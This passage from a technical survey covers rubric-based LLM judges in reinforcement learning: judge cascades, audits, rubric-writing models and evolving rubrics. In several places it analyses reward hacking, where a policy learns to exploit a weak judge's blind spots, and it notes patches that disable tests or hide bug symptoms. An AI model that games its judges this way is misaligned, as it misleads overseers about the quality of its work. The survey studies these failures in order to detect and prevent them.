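| Cascade, one annotator | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, five annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

Each cascade met its target in at least 90 per cent of the trials, as guaranteed. But with five simulated annotators instead of one, the cost more than quadrupled and coverage rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The five-annotator version is cheap only compared with running GPT-4-turbo five times on every pair. The costs include only calls to OpenAI's models and exclude the computing needed to run Mistral-7B.

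At the 85 per cent target, the cascade gave no verdict on more than a third of pairs. People also agreed with one another less often on these pairs, so some may have no clear answer. An evaluation can leave such cases out, but GRPO needs a reward for every rollout. A developer could drop an undecided criterion for the whole group, or accept the last judge's verdict without the guarantee.

### Newer cascades

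Several later papers build on *Trust or Escalate*. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a confidence estimator that learns from data. In the same kind of cascade, this estimator met the target more reliably on all four datasets tested. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to larger sets of responses. Its method first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one response from it or gives no verdict. This is closer than pairwise comparison to judging a group of rollouts, but it yields only a winner.

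Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used much newer judges. Their first judge was Jev, the model that returns probabilities without writing text, and the second was GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. A thousand judgements cost $0.044 with Jev and $12.18 with GPT-6. They fixed the threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. It sent 31 per cent of them to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the cost. Jev added very little to the cost, so the pairs sent to GPT-6 must have been more expensive than average for it to judge. The simple calculation above assumes that every case costs the same, so it would underestimate the cost of such a cascade.

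GPT-5.6 Sol would also have been a better judge to compare with than GPT-6. Over a larger set of judgements, Li and colleagues found that it was 1.1 points more accurate at half the price. A developer who could use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything would save much less by switching to this cascade.

The saving also shrank on harder material. On two new sets of tasks where the correct answer had to be worked out, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to pass 74 per cent of pairs to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the cost. The researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs. With about that many labels, choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy had about a 45 per cent chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead reduced that chance to about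 5 per cent.

Cascades have done less well on rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how cascades would have performed, using the recorded verdicts from their comparison of Jev with three inexpensive language models. On seven of the nine sets of responses, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half its cost. But no cascade that started with Jev and passed cases to an inexpensive model beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

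A cascade is more accurate than its strong judge only if the cheap judge gets some cases right that the strong judge would get wrong. There were few such cases, because when Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models usually gave the same wrong answer. On a set of learners' essays, Jev's confidence did not indicate which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, so sending the least confident cases to the strong judge would be no better than sending random ones.

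### Cascades inside the training loop

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a cascade during reinforcement learning. The judge that needs less compute is a reward model that compares two responses and estimates the difference in their rewards. This estimate can be uncertain because the responses are about equally good, or because they are unlike the model's training data. A strong judge is more likely to help in the second case, so the method measures how far each pair is from the training data and sends the most distant pairs to the strong judge.

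The differences are then combined into advantages:

advantage of a rollout = average of (its reward − another rollout's reward) over the rest of the group

GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation. For the same number of calls to the strong judge, this method produced more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random pairs. The experiment supports using uncertainty to choose cases, but it used a conventional reward model, not a rubric. A rubric-based loop could have further problems, which are discussed below based on analysis rather than experiments.

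The threshold may stop working as the policy changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on responses from some models and tested them on responses from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90 per cent of trials, although coverage at the 85 per cent target was only 55.4 per cent. But those models had not learned to produce responses that the judges in the cascade favour, as a policy in training may.

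Suppose a policy has two bad behaviors that the weak judge scores too highly. The weak judge has low confidence in its scores for the first, so those responses go to the strong judge, which rejects them. Its confidence is high for the second, so those responses never reach the strong judge. Training then discourages the first behavior and reinforces the second. The weak judge may refer fewer responses to the strong judge as its verdicts get worse, and a developer could mistake this drop for progress.

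By step 800, a cascade that started with Xie and colleagues' saturated 8-billion-parameter probe would have sent almost no responses to the strong judge. Measuring how unfamiliar a response is, as Xu and colleagues do, might catch some of the responses the probe misses. Developers could also periodically recalibrate the threshold using labelled responses from the current policy.

Another problem is that equally good rollouts can get different scores if the two judges differ in leniency. Suppose four rollouts all deserve 0.5, but the cheap judge gives each 0.6. Its confidence is low on the fourth, so that rollout goes to the strong judge, which correctly gives it 0.5.

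| Rollout | Judge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Cheap | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Strong | 0.5 | −1.73 |

With the cheap judge alone, all four advantages would have been zero. With the cascade, the more accurate verdict pushes the policy away from the fourth rollout, even though that rollout is as good as the others. If this happens often, the policy learns to avoid responses that make the cheap judge unsure.

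To prevent this, the strong judge could mark the whole group whenever the cheap judge is unsure about one rollout. With groups of eight and the earlier figures, the strong judge would then mark 73 per cent of rollouts, and the mean cost would rise from 4 to about 15.5. The cost would be lower if uncertain rollouts clustered in the same groups. With a rubric, the strong judge could re-mark only the uncertain criterion for every rollout in the group. Another option is to compare pairs, as Xu and colleagues do, so that a single judge decides each comparison. But the size of the estimated difference may still depend on which judge supplied it.

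### Auditing a random sample

In the first example, auditing a random 1 per cent of the cases that the cheap judge keeps would raise the mean cost only from 4 to 4.17. With 5,120 verdicts per step, this would yield about 870 audited verdicts in 20 steps. If the errors are independent, that is enough to measure a 5 per cent error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues used their reference panel similarly, on fixed test prompts. An audit can detect an error by the cheap judge only if whoever supplies the trusted labels doesn't make the same error.

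An audit can also correct an average calculated from cheap verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number of cheap labels with a small number of trusted ones:

estimate = average of the cheap labels + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the audited sample

Suppose the cheap judge marks 10,000 criteria and finds 70 per cent of them met. Both judges also mark a separate random sample of 200 criteria. The cheap judge finds 136 of these met (68 per cent), and the trusted judge finds 120 (60 per cent). The cheap judge's figure in the sample is 8 percentage points too high, so subtracting 8 points from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 62 per cent.

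The corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the trusted labels alone. If the weaker judge wrongly credited 20 criteria in the sample and wrongly rejected 4, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 trusted labels alone. Matching that precision with only trusted labels would take about 400 of them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. In the example, the false credit rate is 25 per cent and the false rejection rate is 3.3 per cent. A simple version of the correction is:

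true share = (cheap share − false credit rate) / (1 − false credit rate − false rejection rate)

This gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.717, or about 63 per cent. In training, a developer would have to keep measuring the error rates, because they change with the policy.

Both methods correct an average but not the individual verdicts, so they don't improve a GRPO update. They can help a developer decide when to stop training, replace the judge or reset a cascade's threshold.

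### How many trusted labels an audit can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much cheap verdicts can reduce the need for trusted ones. With an unlimited number of cheap verdicts, the trusted labels are worth at most this many times their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the cheap and trusted verdicts. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, and is right at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The cheap verdicts can then at best halve the number of trusted verdicts needed.

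Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge accurately grades 90 per cent of the correct answers and 90 per cent of the incorrect ones. Then ρ² is 0.39, and each trusted label is worth at most 1.64 labels. A judge that called every answer correct would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would save no trusted labels because its verdicts never vary.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, with judges such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when a strong judge evaluated a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little.

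The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, its verdicts can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of up to eight. This may be true of many rubric criteria, since checking whether a response mentions a drug interaction is easier than knowing to mention it. But as the policy meets more of the criteria, its score may exceed the judge's accuracy, and the limit is then a factor of two. The weaker judge's verdicts may therefore save fewer trusted labels late in training, when the policy has had more time to learn that judge's mistakes.

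The theorem also assumes that the trusted labels come from a random sample. The cases a cascade passes on to the strong judge are not a random sample, so a developer can't use them as the audit sample in the formula for prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain when unsure can bias an evaluation if abstention is related to how well the evaluated model performs.

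### Autorubric's check with a second judge

Rao and Callison-Burch used a second judge to check a small training run with their toolkit, *Autorubric*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 50 steps on instruction-following prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and spent about $12 on judging. They tested the policy on 81 validation prompts every five steps and chose the version from step 25 because it scored highest. Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.795, up from 0.756 before training.

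GPT-5.4-mini then judged the original policy and the chosen version. The gain fell to 0.023, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if training had no effect (p = 0.243). The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that about 40 per cent of the original gain came from exploiting Gemini 3 Flash.

Both policies wrote new responses for the second test, so the responses changed along with the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had also used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten versions and to measure the gain. The chosen version probably benefited from some luck, so its score would likely fall on new responses even with the original judge. The second result is also uncertain enough to be compatible with either no gain or the full 0.039.

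A better check would have both judges mark the same stored responses, on prompts that were not used to choose the version. For 81 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria, GPT-5.4-mini would give only about 1,200 verdicts for the two policies together. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain as small as the second one would require roughly 460 prompts.

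## Writing rubrics that a cheap judge can apply

Before judging begins, a developer can also have a strong model write criteria that a weaker judge can apply. The strong model supplies the subject knowledge, so the judge mainly has to compare each response with the criteria.

Having a strong model write rubrics for a cheap judge can save a lot, because the strong model runs only once per prompt. Suppose judging a whole response costs 1 unit with the cheap judge and 20 with the strong model, and writing a rubric costs 40. Judging eight rollouts then costs 160 units with the strong model alone, but 40 + 8 = 48 if it writes a rubric for the cheap judge. If training passes through the data three times, the same rubric serves 24 rollouts, and the cost per rollout falls from 6 units to about 2.7. The strong model can also write the rubrics before training starts, so it doesn't have to delay any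 step.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025) uses 70 preference pairs to learn a small set of general criteria, each with concrete checks. A judge can reuse these criteria for any prompt, which spreads the work of creating them over even more evaluations. With them, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91 per cent on RewardBench 2, a test where the judge mostly picks the best of four responses. But a general rubric can't include the facts needed to judge answers to a particular question.

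### What a specific criterion leaves to the judge

Suppose a prompt asks how blood clots. The table compares one vague criterion with three narrow checks that could replace it.

| Criterion | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| The response explains clotting accurately. | Know the process, decide which steps matter and notice any error |
| It says that platelets stick to the damaged vessel and form a plug. | Find this statement or a paraphrase of it |
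| It says that thrombin turns fibrinogen into fibrin. | Find the statement and check that the two substances are in the right order |
| It says that strands of fibrin hold the plug together. | Find this statement or a paraphrase of it |

If a response says that thrombin turns fibrin into fibrinogen, a judge with the vague criterion has to know that this is backwards, while a judge with the narrow checks only has to notice that the response contradicts the criterion.

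However, the narrow checks cover only what the rubric's writer thought of. A response could meet all three and also claim that vitamin K prevents clotting, when the body needs it to make clotting factors. A knowledgeable judge with the vague criterion might catch this, but no judge applying the three checks would have a reason to mark it down. Shan and Shao point out that rubrics for individual prompts depend on the reliability of both the writer and the judge.

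### Checklists written from a code repository

In software repair, many of the facts a judge needs are in the code rather than the bug description. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, therefore let the rubric writer read the code first. A frontier model receives the description, explores the repository with ordinary coding tools, and writes a weighted checklist. The checklist has four parts: whether a patch edits the right files and no others, does what the description requires, avoids cheating such as disabling tests, and will run. A separate judge reads each patch and answers yes or no to each item. The judge doesn't run any code, so the developer doesn't need a working test environment for every problem.

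They tried this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. Two models each wrote 16 patches per problem, and each method chose the patch it rated highest. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's own tests. The last three rows are calculated from the differences Raghavendra and colleagues report.

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
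|---|---|---|
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics, no access to the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Classifier that rates patches directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |

When the rubric writer had no access to the repository, selecting patches with its rubrics solved 20 fewer problems for one model and 7 fewer for the other. On Qwen3-32B's patches, these rubrics did no better than the classifier, so the advantage there came from what the writer had learned from the code, not from the checklist format. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that a lightweight judge applied the rubrics nearly as well as a frontier model. They used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit them.

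The benchmark has serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. All the methods faced the same tests, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than their percentage scores. But OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, and a rubric writer that remembers the real fix has an advantage it wouldn't have on new code.

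Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In 54 per cent of these cases, the low score reflected a real weakness, such as hiding the symptom of a bug without removing its cause. The other 46 per cent included cases where criteria were redundant, or so specific that they could penalise a valid fix for differing from the one the rubric's writer had in mind.

### Training a writer for a small judge

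A model much smaller than a frontier model can also write rubrics. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (May 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write rubrics for Qwen3-1.7B, a judge that stayed fixed throughout. Qwen3-8B was also the policy, and training alternated between the two roles.

To train the writer, they take a question and two responses, one of which they assume is better. The writer sees only the question and proposes several rubrics. The judge scores both responses with each rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rubric earns:

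reward = 0.7 × (score of better response − score of worse response) + 0.3 × format

The format score is 1 if the rubric follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. If a valid rubric leads the judge to score the better response 0.8 and the worse one 0.5, the rubric receives a reward of 0.51. The reward is 0.30 if the judge scores both the same, and 0.09 if it scores the better response 0.5 and the worse one 0.8. GRPO then trains the writer on these rewards.

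No person labels the responses. The main set-up assumes that the policy improves during training, so it treats the current policy's response as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the policy has instead learned a bad behaviour, the rubric writer can earn reward for criteria that favour that behaviour.

The trained rubrics helped the small judge. On RewardBench 2, where guessing would get about 25 per cent, the judge scored 46.0 per cent with them, 36.6 with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 26.2 with rubrics by the untrained Qwen3-8B. They helped less on HealthBench and ResearchQA, where expert-written rubrics determined the correct order of each pair of responses and guessing would get 50 per cent. With the trained rubrics, the judge ordered 58.4 per cent of pairs correctly on HealthBench and 59.3 per cent on ResearchQA, compared with 52.5 and 51.0 per cent with GPT-4.1's.

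The policy trained with EvoLM averaged 69.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics and the same judge. About 90 per cent of that gap comes from a single programming test, HumanEval+, where the scores were 86.2 and 58.7. A policy trained with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5, slightly more than the one trained with GPT-4.1's. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically write better rubrics for a small judge. The comparison leaves out the policy's score before training, so it can't be used to work out how much any of these rewards improved the policy.

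### How the rubrics changed

For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained rubric writer produced five equally weighted criteria. One of them, "Correctly calculates the maximum area", requires the judge to solve the problem. The trained writer gave 80 per cent of the weight to a criterion that states the answer, 144, so the judge only has to look for that number.

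Over 100 test prompts, training the writer cut the share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", from 21.9 to 0.3 per cent, and raised the share that contained a specific value from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. Training made such specific criteria more common, but the idea came from the prompt, which already tells the writer to state the answer to short-answer questions in one criterion, with a weight such as 0.8. The rectangle rubric did so by step 100. Li and colleagues instead describe this as something the writer discovers because it earns reward.

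*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) repeated the alternating training and got less clean results. Labels made up 12 per cent of criteria at step 1,000, and 18 per cent of rubrics didn't follow the required layout, compared with about 1 per cent in the original. In 27 to 44 per cent of groups, every rollout got the same reward, though the responses in some of these groups may have been alike. Chen and colleagues were testing the method as a rival to their own, but their results suggest that steady improvement in EvoLM's rubrics is not guaranteed.

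### Using the rubrics with other judges

A writer that trains with one judge may learn that judge's quirks. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also trained writers with five small judges from four model families. One version of the reward used the average margin across the five. Another gave each judge a vote on which response was better and used:

reward = share of judges that prefer the better response − (1 − agreement)

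Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, measures agreement. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 when different judges apply the rubrics. Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were not used to train the writers.

| Judge applying the rubric | Untrained writer | Trained with one judge | Five judges, margin | Five judges, votes and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 45.7% |
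| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% | 43.9% | 38.3% | 45.1% |

Rubrics from the writer trained with a single judge worked well with a larger judge from the same family, but added little with OLMo-3-7B. They slightly lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy, from 30.1 to 28.7 per cent, though they helped it on a second test, JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that all the writers trained with several judges beat the one trained with a single judge. With OLMo-3-7B, the margin version did worse than the untrained writer. The version with votes and agreement did transfer better, and on JudgeBench it raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 40.2 to 46.2 per cent. But the policies trained with five judges averaged between 66.2 and 67.7, below the 69.3 with one judge, and each response needed five scores instead of one.

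### Did a 0.6-billion-parameter judge beat a 14-billion one?

According to *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, an online summary of workshop papers, policies in *Self-Evolving Rubrics: Interpretable Instance-Level Criteria for Scalable RL* averaged 70.0 when trained with a fixed 0.6-billion-parameter judge and 66.7 when trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists the paper as a spotlight.

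The workshop paper is probably an early version of EvoLM. A conference abstract, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, links the two. Its title is EvoLM's subtitle, and its main score, 69.5, matches a row in EvoLM's results for the same simpler reward, which is 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The abstract also reports 70.0 with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, the same result the summary gives for the workshop paper.

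In the abstract, however, 66.7 is the score with GPT-4.1's rubrics, not with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The summary may have confused the two. The full EvoLM paper gives the opposite order for the two judges:

| Judge (Qwen3) | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 69.3 |
| 4B | 61.6% | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5% | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6% | 69.0 |
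| 32B | 66.5% | 67.7 |

Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer anew with each judge, so their results don't show the effect of changing the judge while keeping the rubrics fixed. They suggest that larger judges handle vague criteria better, so training puts less pressure on the writer to be precise. But the policy's average neither rises nor falls steadily with judge size, and the paper doesn't estimate how much results vary between runs. The policies' scores on HumanEval+ ranged from 72.3 to 86.2, and that benchmark alone can move the average by more than a point.

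The 0.6-billion-parameter judge did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, yet the policy trained with it scored about as well as those trained with the other judges. Perhaps the judge was more accurate on the training prompts, or perhaps these benchmarks depend little on the quality of the reward. Until someone rules out the second explanation, the table is weak evidence that good rubrics make up for a weak judge.

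### Training the judge as well

EvoLM adapts the writer to a fixed judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains both. The writer and the judge both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgements. The judge is then trained to choose the better of two responses while the rubrics stay fixed, and it earns a reward when its choice matches the preference label. Next, the writer is trained while the judge stays fixed, and it earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the labelled choice. The two stages then repeat.

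Training starts with the judge because the writer's early updates are noisier. The writer's reward varies with both the rubric it happens to try and the judge's mistakes. When the rubrics are fixed, only the judge's own uncertainty adds noise to the judge's updates. Xu and colleagues prove that the judge's updates are therefore less noisy, assuming the writer's updates aren't much smaller than the judge's.

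On ten tests of choosing between responses, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 per cent when it played both roles without training. An earlier system that learned only by imitation averaged 70.1 per cent. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 per cent, slightly above the 74.0 per cent of the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the comparison. Training both models therefore produced a capable small judge, but this training requires preference labels, which EvoLM does not need.

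Pairwise judging can also require more judge calls. When Rubric-ARM supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, the judge compares each rollout with a reference response in both orders, so eight rollouts take 16 calls, compared with 8 in EvoLM. Each rollout can earn only 0, 0.5 or 1, so ties are common.

Li and colleagues trained their own policy with Rubric-ARM's published writer and judge. It averaged 67.5, compared with 69.3 for EvoLM. Rubric-ARM was more accurate on RewardBench 2, scoring 56.1 per cent to EvoLM's 46.0. But Li and colleagues kept both Rubric-ARM models fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method could do if those models kept training alongside the policy.

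### What narrow checks cost

Specific criteria usually take more words. EvoLM's trained rubrics had three criteria of 112 characters on average, about a fifth more text in total than the untrained writer's five shorter ones. With different instructions, training led to an average of 11.4 criteria of 73 characters, nearly three times as much text as the untrained writer's rubrics. A judge that considers each criterion separately would need more than twice as many calls for these as for the untrained writer's five.

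A criterion that states a fact also passes the writer's mistakes on to the judge. If the writer miscalculates the rectangle's area as 140, the judge rejects every correct rollout, and so does a better judge that follows the rubric. At step 500, the rubric said that the area equals "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which can be read as either 144 or 288. The risk is greater when one model is both writer and policy, because the same error can appear in the rubric and the rollouts, and training then reinforces it.

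Rewarding a rubric writer for criteria that help a small judge tell good responses from bad ones may also remove criteria that matter. One of EvoLM's prompts asks for a 500-word article in three sections. At training step 100, the rubric had a criterion for the word count, but by step 1,000 it had none. A small judge probably can't count 500 words reliably, so the criterion would have earned the rubric writer little reward.

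Qualities such as tone are harder to replace with checks. Another user says they feel a constant sense of dread and asks for help understanding it. The early rubric gave 40 per cent of the weight to explaining the feeling and 30 per cent to clear, empathetic language. The final one gave 60 per cent to coping strategies, such as grounding techniques, and 10 per cent to an empathetic tone. A response that lists techniques could score well without helping the user understand the dread. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had a more general form of this problem, since they gave most of their weight to things a response should include.

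Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that rubrics help a cheap judge most on precise instructions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini. The rubrics raised its accuracy on precise instructions from 13.2 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered it on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6 per cent. A developer whose prompts include both kinds could run the same comparison on each and use rubrics only where they help.

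## Revising the rubric while the policy trains

A rubric that separates good responses from bad ones at the start of training may stop doing so later, even if the judge applies it correctly. As the policy improves, more of the criteria stop distinguishing between its rollouts because every rollout meets them. The policy also picks up faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Developers can revise the rubric during training, but each revision takes extra model calls and makes earlier scores harder to compare with later ones.

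### Why a fixed rubric wears out

GRPO can learn from a criterion only if some rollouts in a group meet it and others don't. If the policy meets a criterion with probability p, independently for each of eight rollouts, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is:

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is under 1 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 43 per cent when p is 90 per cent and 85 per cent when p is 98 per cent. The judge does the same amount of work in all three cases.

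Some criteria have little effect from the start. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, drew up a fixed set of 21 criteria and checked them on 720 rollouts by the untrained policy. The failure rate was 81.8 per cent for protecting secret values, but only 2.8 per cent for using only the allowed tools. In groups of eight, all eight rollouts would pass the tools criterion about 80 per cent of the time. Eight criteria didn't apply to some rollouts, and one of these, on the correct handling of time, applied to only 29.9 per cent of rollouts.

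Revising rubrics only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of rollouts from training with their own method, which changes the rubrics along with the policy. In 24.5 per cent of groups, every rollout got the same reward, almost always because every rollout met every criterion.

A fixed rubric also can't reward or penalise what its writer didn't foresee. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favour the better one.

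They also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead the policy. If the ideal rubric consists of the existing criteria and some missing ones, then:

error in the policy's update ≤ G × total size of the missing weights

G is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of a response's log-probability. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 6 and a revision adds criteria with a total weight of 4, the limit falls to a third of its previous value. This holds only if the new criteria belong in the ideal rubric with those weights and the judge applies them correctly. A mistaken criterion can make the update worse.

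*RARE* (2026) tests how a single rubric revision affects a policy that writes video scripts. For each of three production styles, the experiment split training into two branches at the first accepted revision. One branch kept the original rubric and the other switched to the revised one, but both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in the same order. After 20 steps, the revised rubric had produced better scripts in all three styles, as scored by measures that stayed fixed. Because only the rubric differed, this is cleaner evidence than a comparison of whole methods, but it covers only one revision and a short stretch of training.

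### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues keep a separate pool of criteria for each prompt. Before training, they search the web for the prompt and give the results to the rubric writer, GPT-4.1, which writes initial criteria that stay in the pool throughout training. For about 4,000 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, they start instead with the rubrics that came with the data.

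At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the prompt, all the policy's responses, the material the policy found, and the current pool of criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts that the pool doesn't cover yet, and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. If one rollout finds an important fact, GPT-4.1 can turn it into a criterion for all the others.

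GPT-4.1-mini scores each response on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program then removes any added criterion on which all responses scored the same. From the rest, it keeps a fixed number whose scores have the highest standard deviation, which limits the size of the pool and the judge's workload.

Ranking by spread favours criteria that about half the responses meet. With eight responses and yes-or-no scores, a criterion that four of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that seven meet has 0.33. A criterion that catches a dangerous error in only one response could therefore lose its place in the rubric to a style criterion that half the responses meet.

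The rule can also remove a criterion too soon. If all eight responses copy retrieved text, they all score the same on a criterion against copying, so the rule drops it from the pool. The criterion provided no training signal in that group, but it would have been useful the next time the prompt came up if one rollout had then avoided copying. The writer would have to notice the fault again before the criterion could return to the pool.

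*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports a further weakness, found while running DR Tulu's published code as a baseline. In one example, the writer copied two existing criteria word for word but reversed the sign of their weights. A response that met one of these criteria earned 1 point and lost 1 point, so it scored the same as a response that didn't. The copies had as much spread as the originals, so the rule gave no grounds for removing them. Qwen 3.5 9B was both writer and judge in that experiment, and GPT-4.1 may make this mistake less often.

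When every rollout meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) adds more specific versions of it instead of dropping it. A model proposes these from the question and the criterion, without seeing the rollouts. For example, it might turn "advises seeing a doctor" into "says how soon to see a doctor". The judge tries the proposals on the current rollouts, and the method keeps up to three that some rollouts meet and others don't. The original criterion shares its weight with the new ones, so the policy is still rewarded for meeting it and the topic's total weight stays the same.

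Evolving rubrics made a modest difference to DR Tulu. Without them, the policy's average on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The quality of the initial rubrics mattered about as much. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps with fixed rubrics, starting from a policy that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. It reached 54.8 with one general rubric for all prompts, 55.6 with prompt-specific rubrics written without a web search, and 56.7 with prompt-specific rubrics based on a search. The search happens once per prompt, while evolving rubrics require the rubric writer to read new rollouts at every step.

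The model that writes the criteria may not need to be strong. When Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT-4.1 as writer and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when trained with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The 1.3-point difference can't be attributed to the writer alone, because the judge changed too. Qwen3-8B was also given only the final answers when writing criteria, because its context was too short for the searches.

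### Four other designs

Other methods revise the rubric at different times and with different models. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues) compares pairs of responses. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords criteria between stages of training. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria on made-up responses before training starts.

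| Method | When the rubric changes | Rubric writer | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every step | o3-mini | One call for each pair of responses |
| EvoRubrics | Every step | A trained copy of the policy's base model | Judging each answer with four rubrics |
| MetaRubric | Between stages of training | GPT-5.4-mini | Testing each revision on 20 cases |
| Rubrics on Trial | Before training only | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Writing and comparing test responses |

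In OnlineRubrics, each prompt gets eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control, either the original policy or the version from the previous step. For each of the eight pairs, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. These join the human-written rubric, which averages 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. The policy did up to 8 per cent better than with the human-written rubrics alone.

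The rubric writer may use only what appears in the responses, so it can't identify a fault that both responses in a pair share. The original policy should therefore be the better control, because it lacks the habits the current policy developed during training. In practice, the previous step's policy worked about as well.

### What OnlineRubrics and EvoRubrics cost

Ding and colleagues compared the resources three methods used on the same eight GPUs, with four rollouts per prompt and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. They counted each response the judge scored against a rubric as one external call.

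| Method | Prompts per step | External calls per step | Hours for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 8 | 32 | 33.9 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8 | 40 | 42.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 4 | about 80 | 60.5 |

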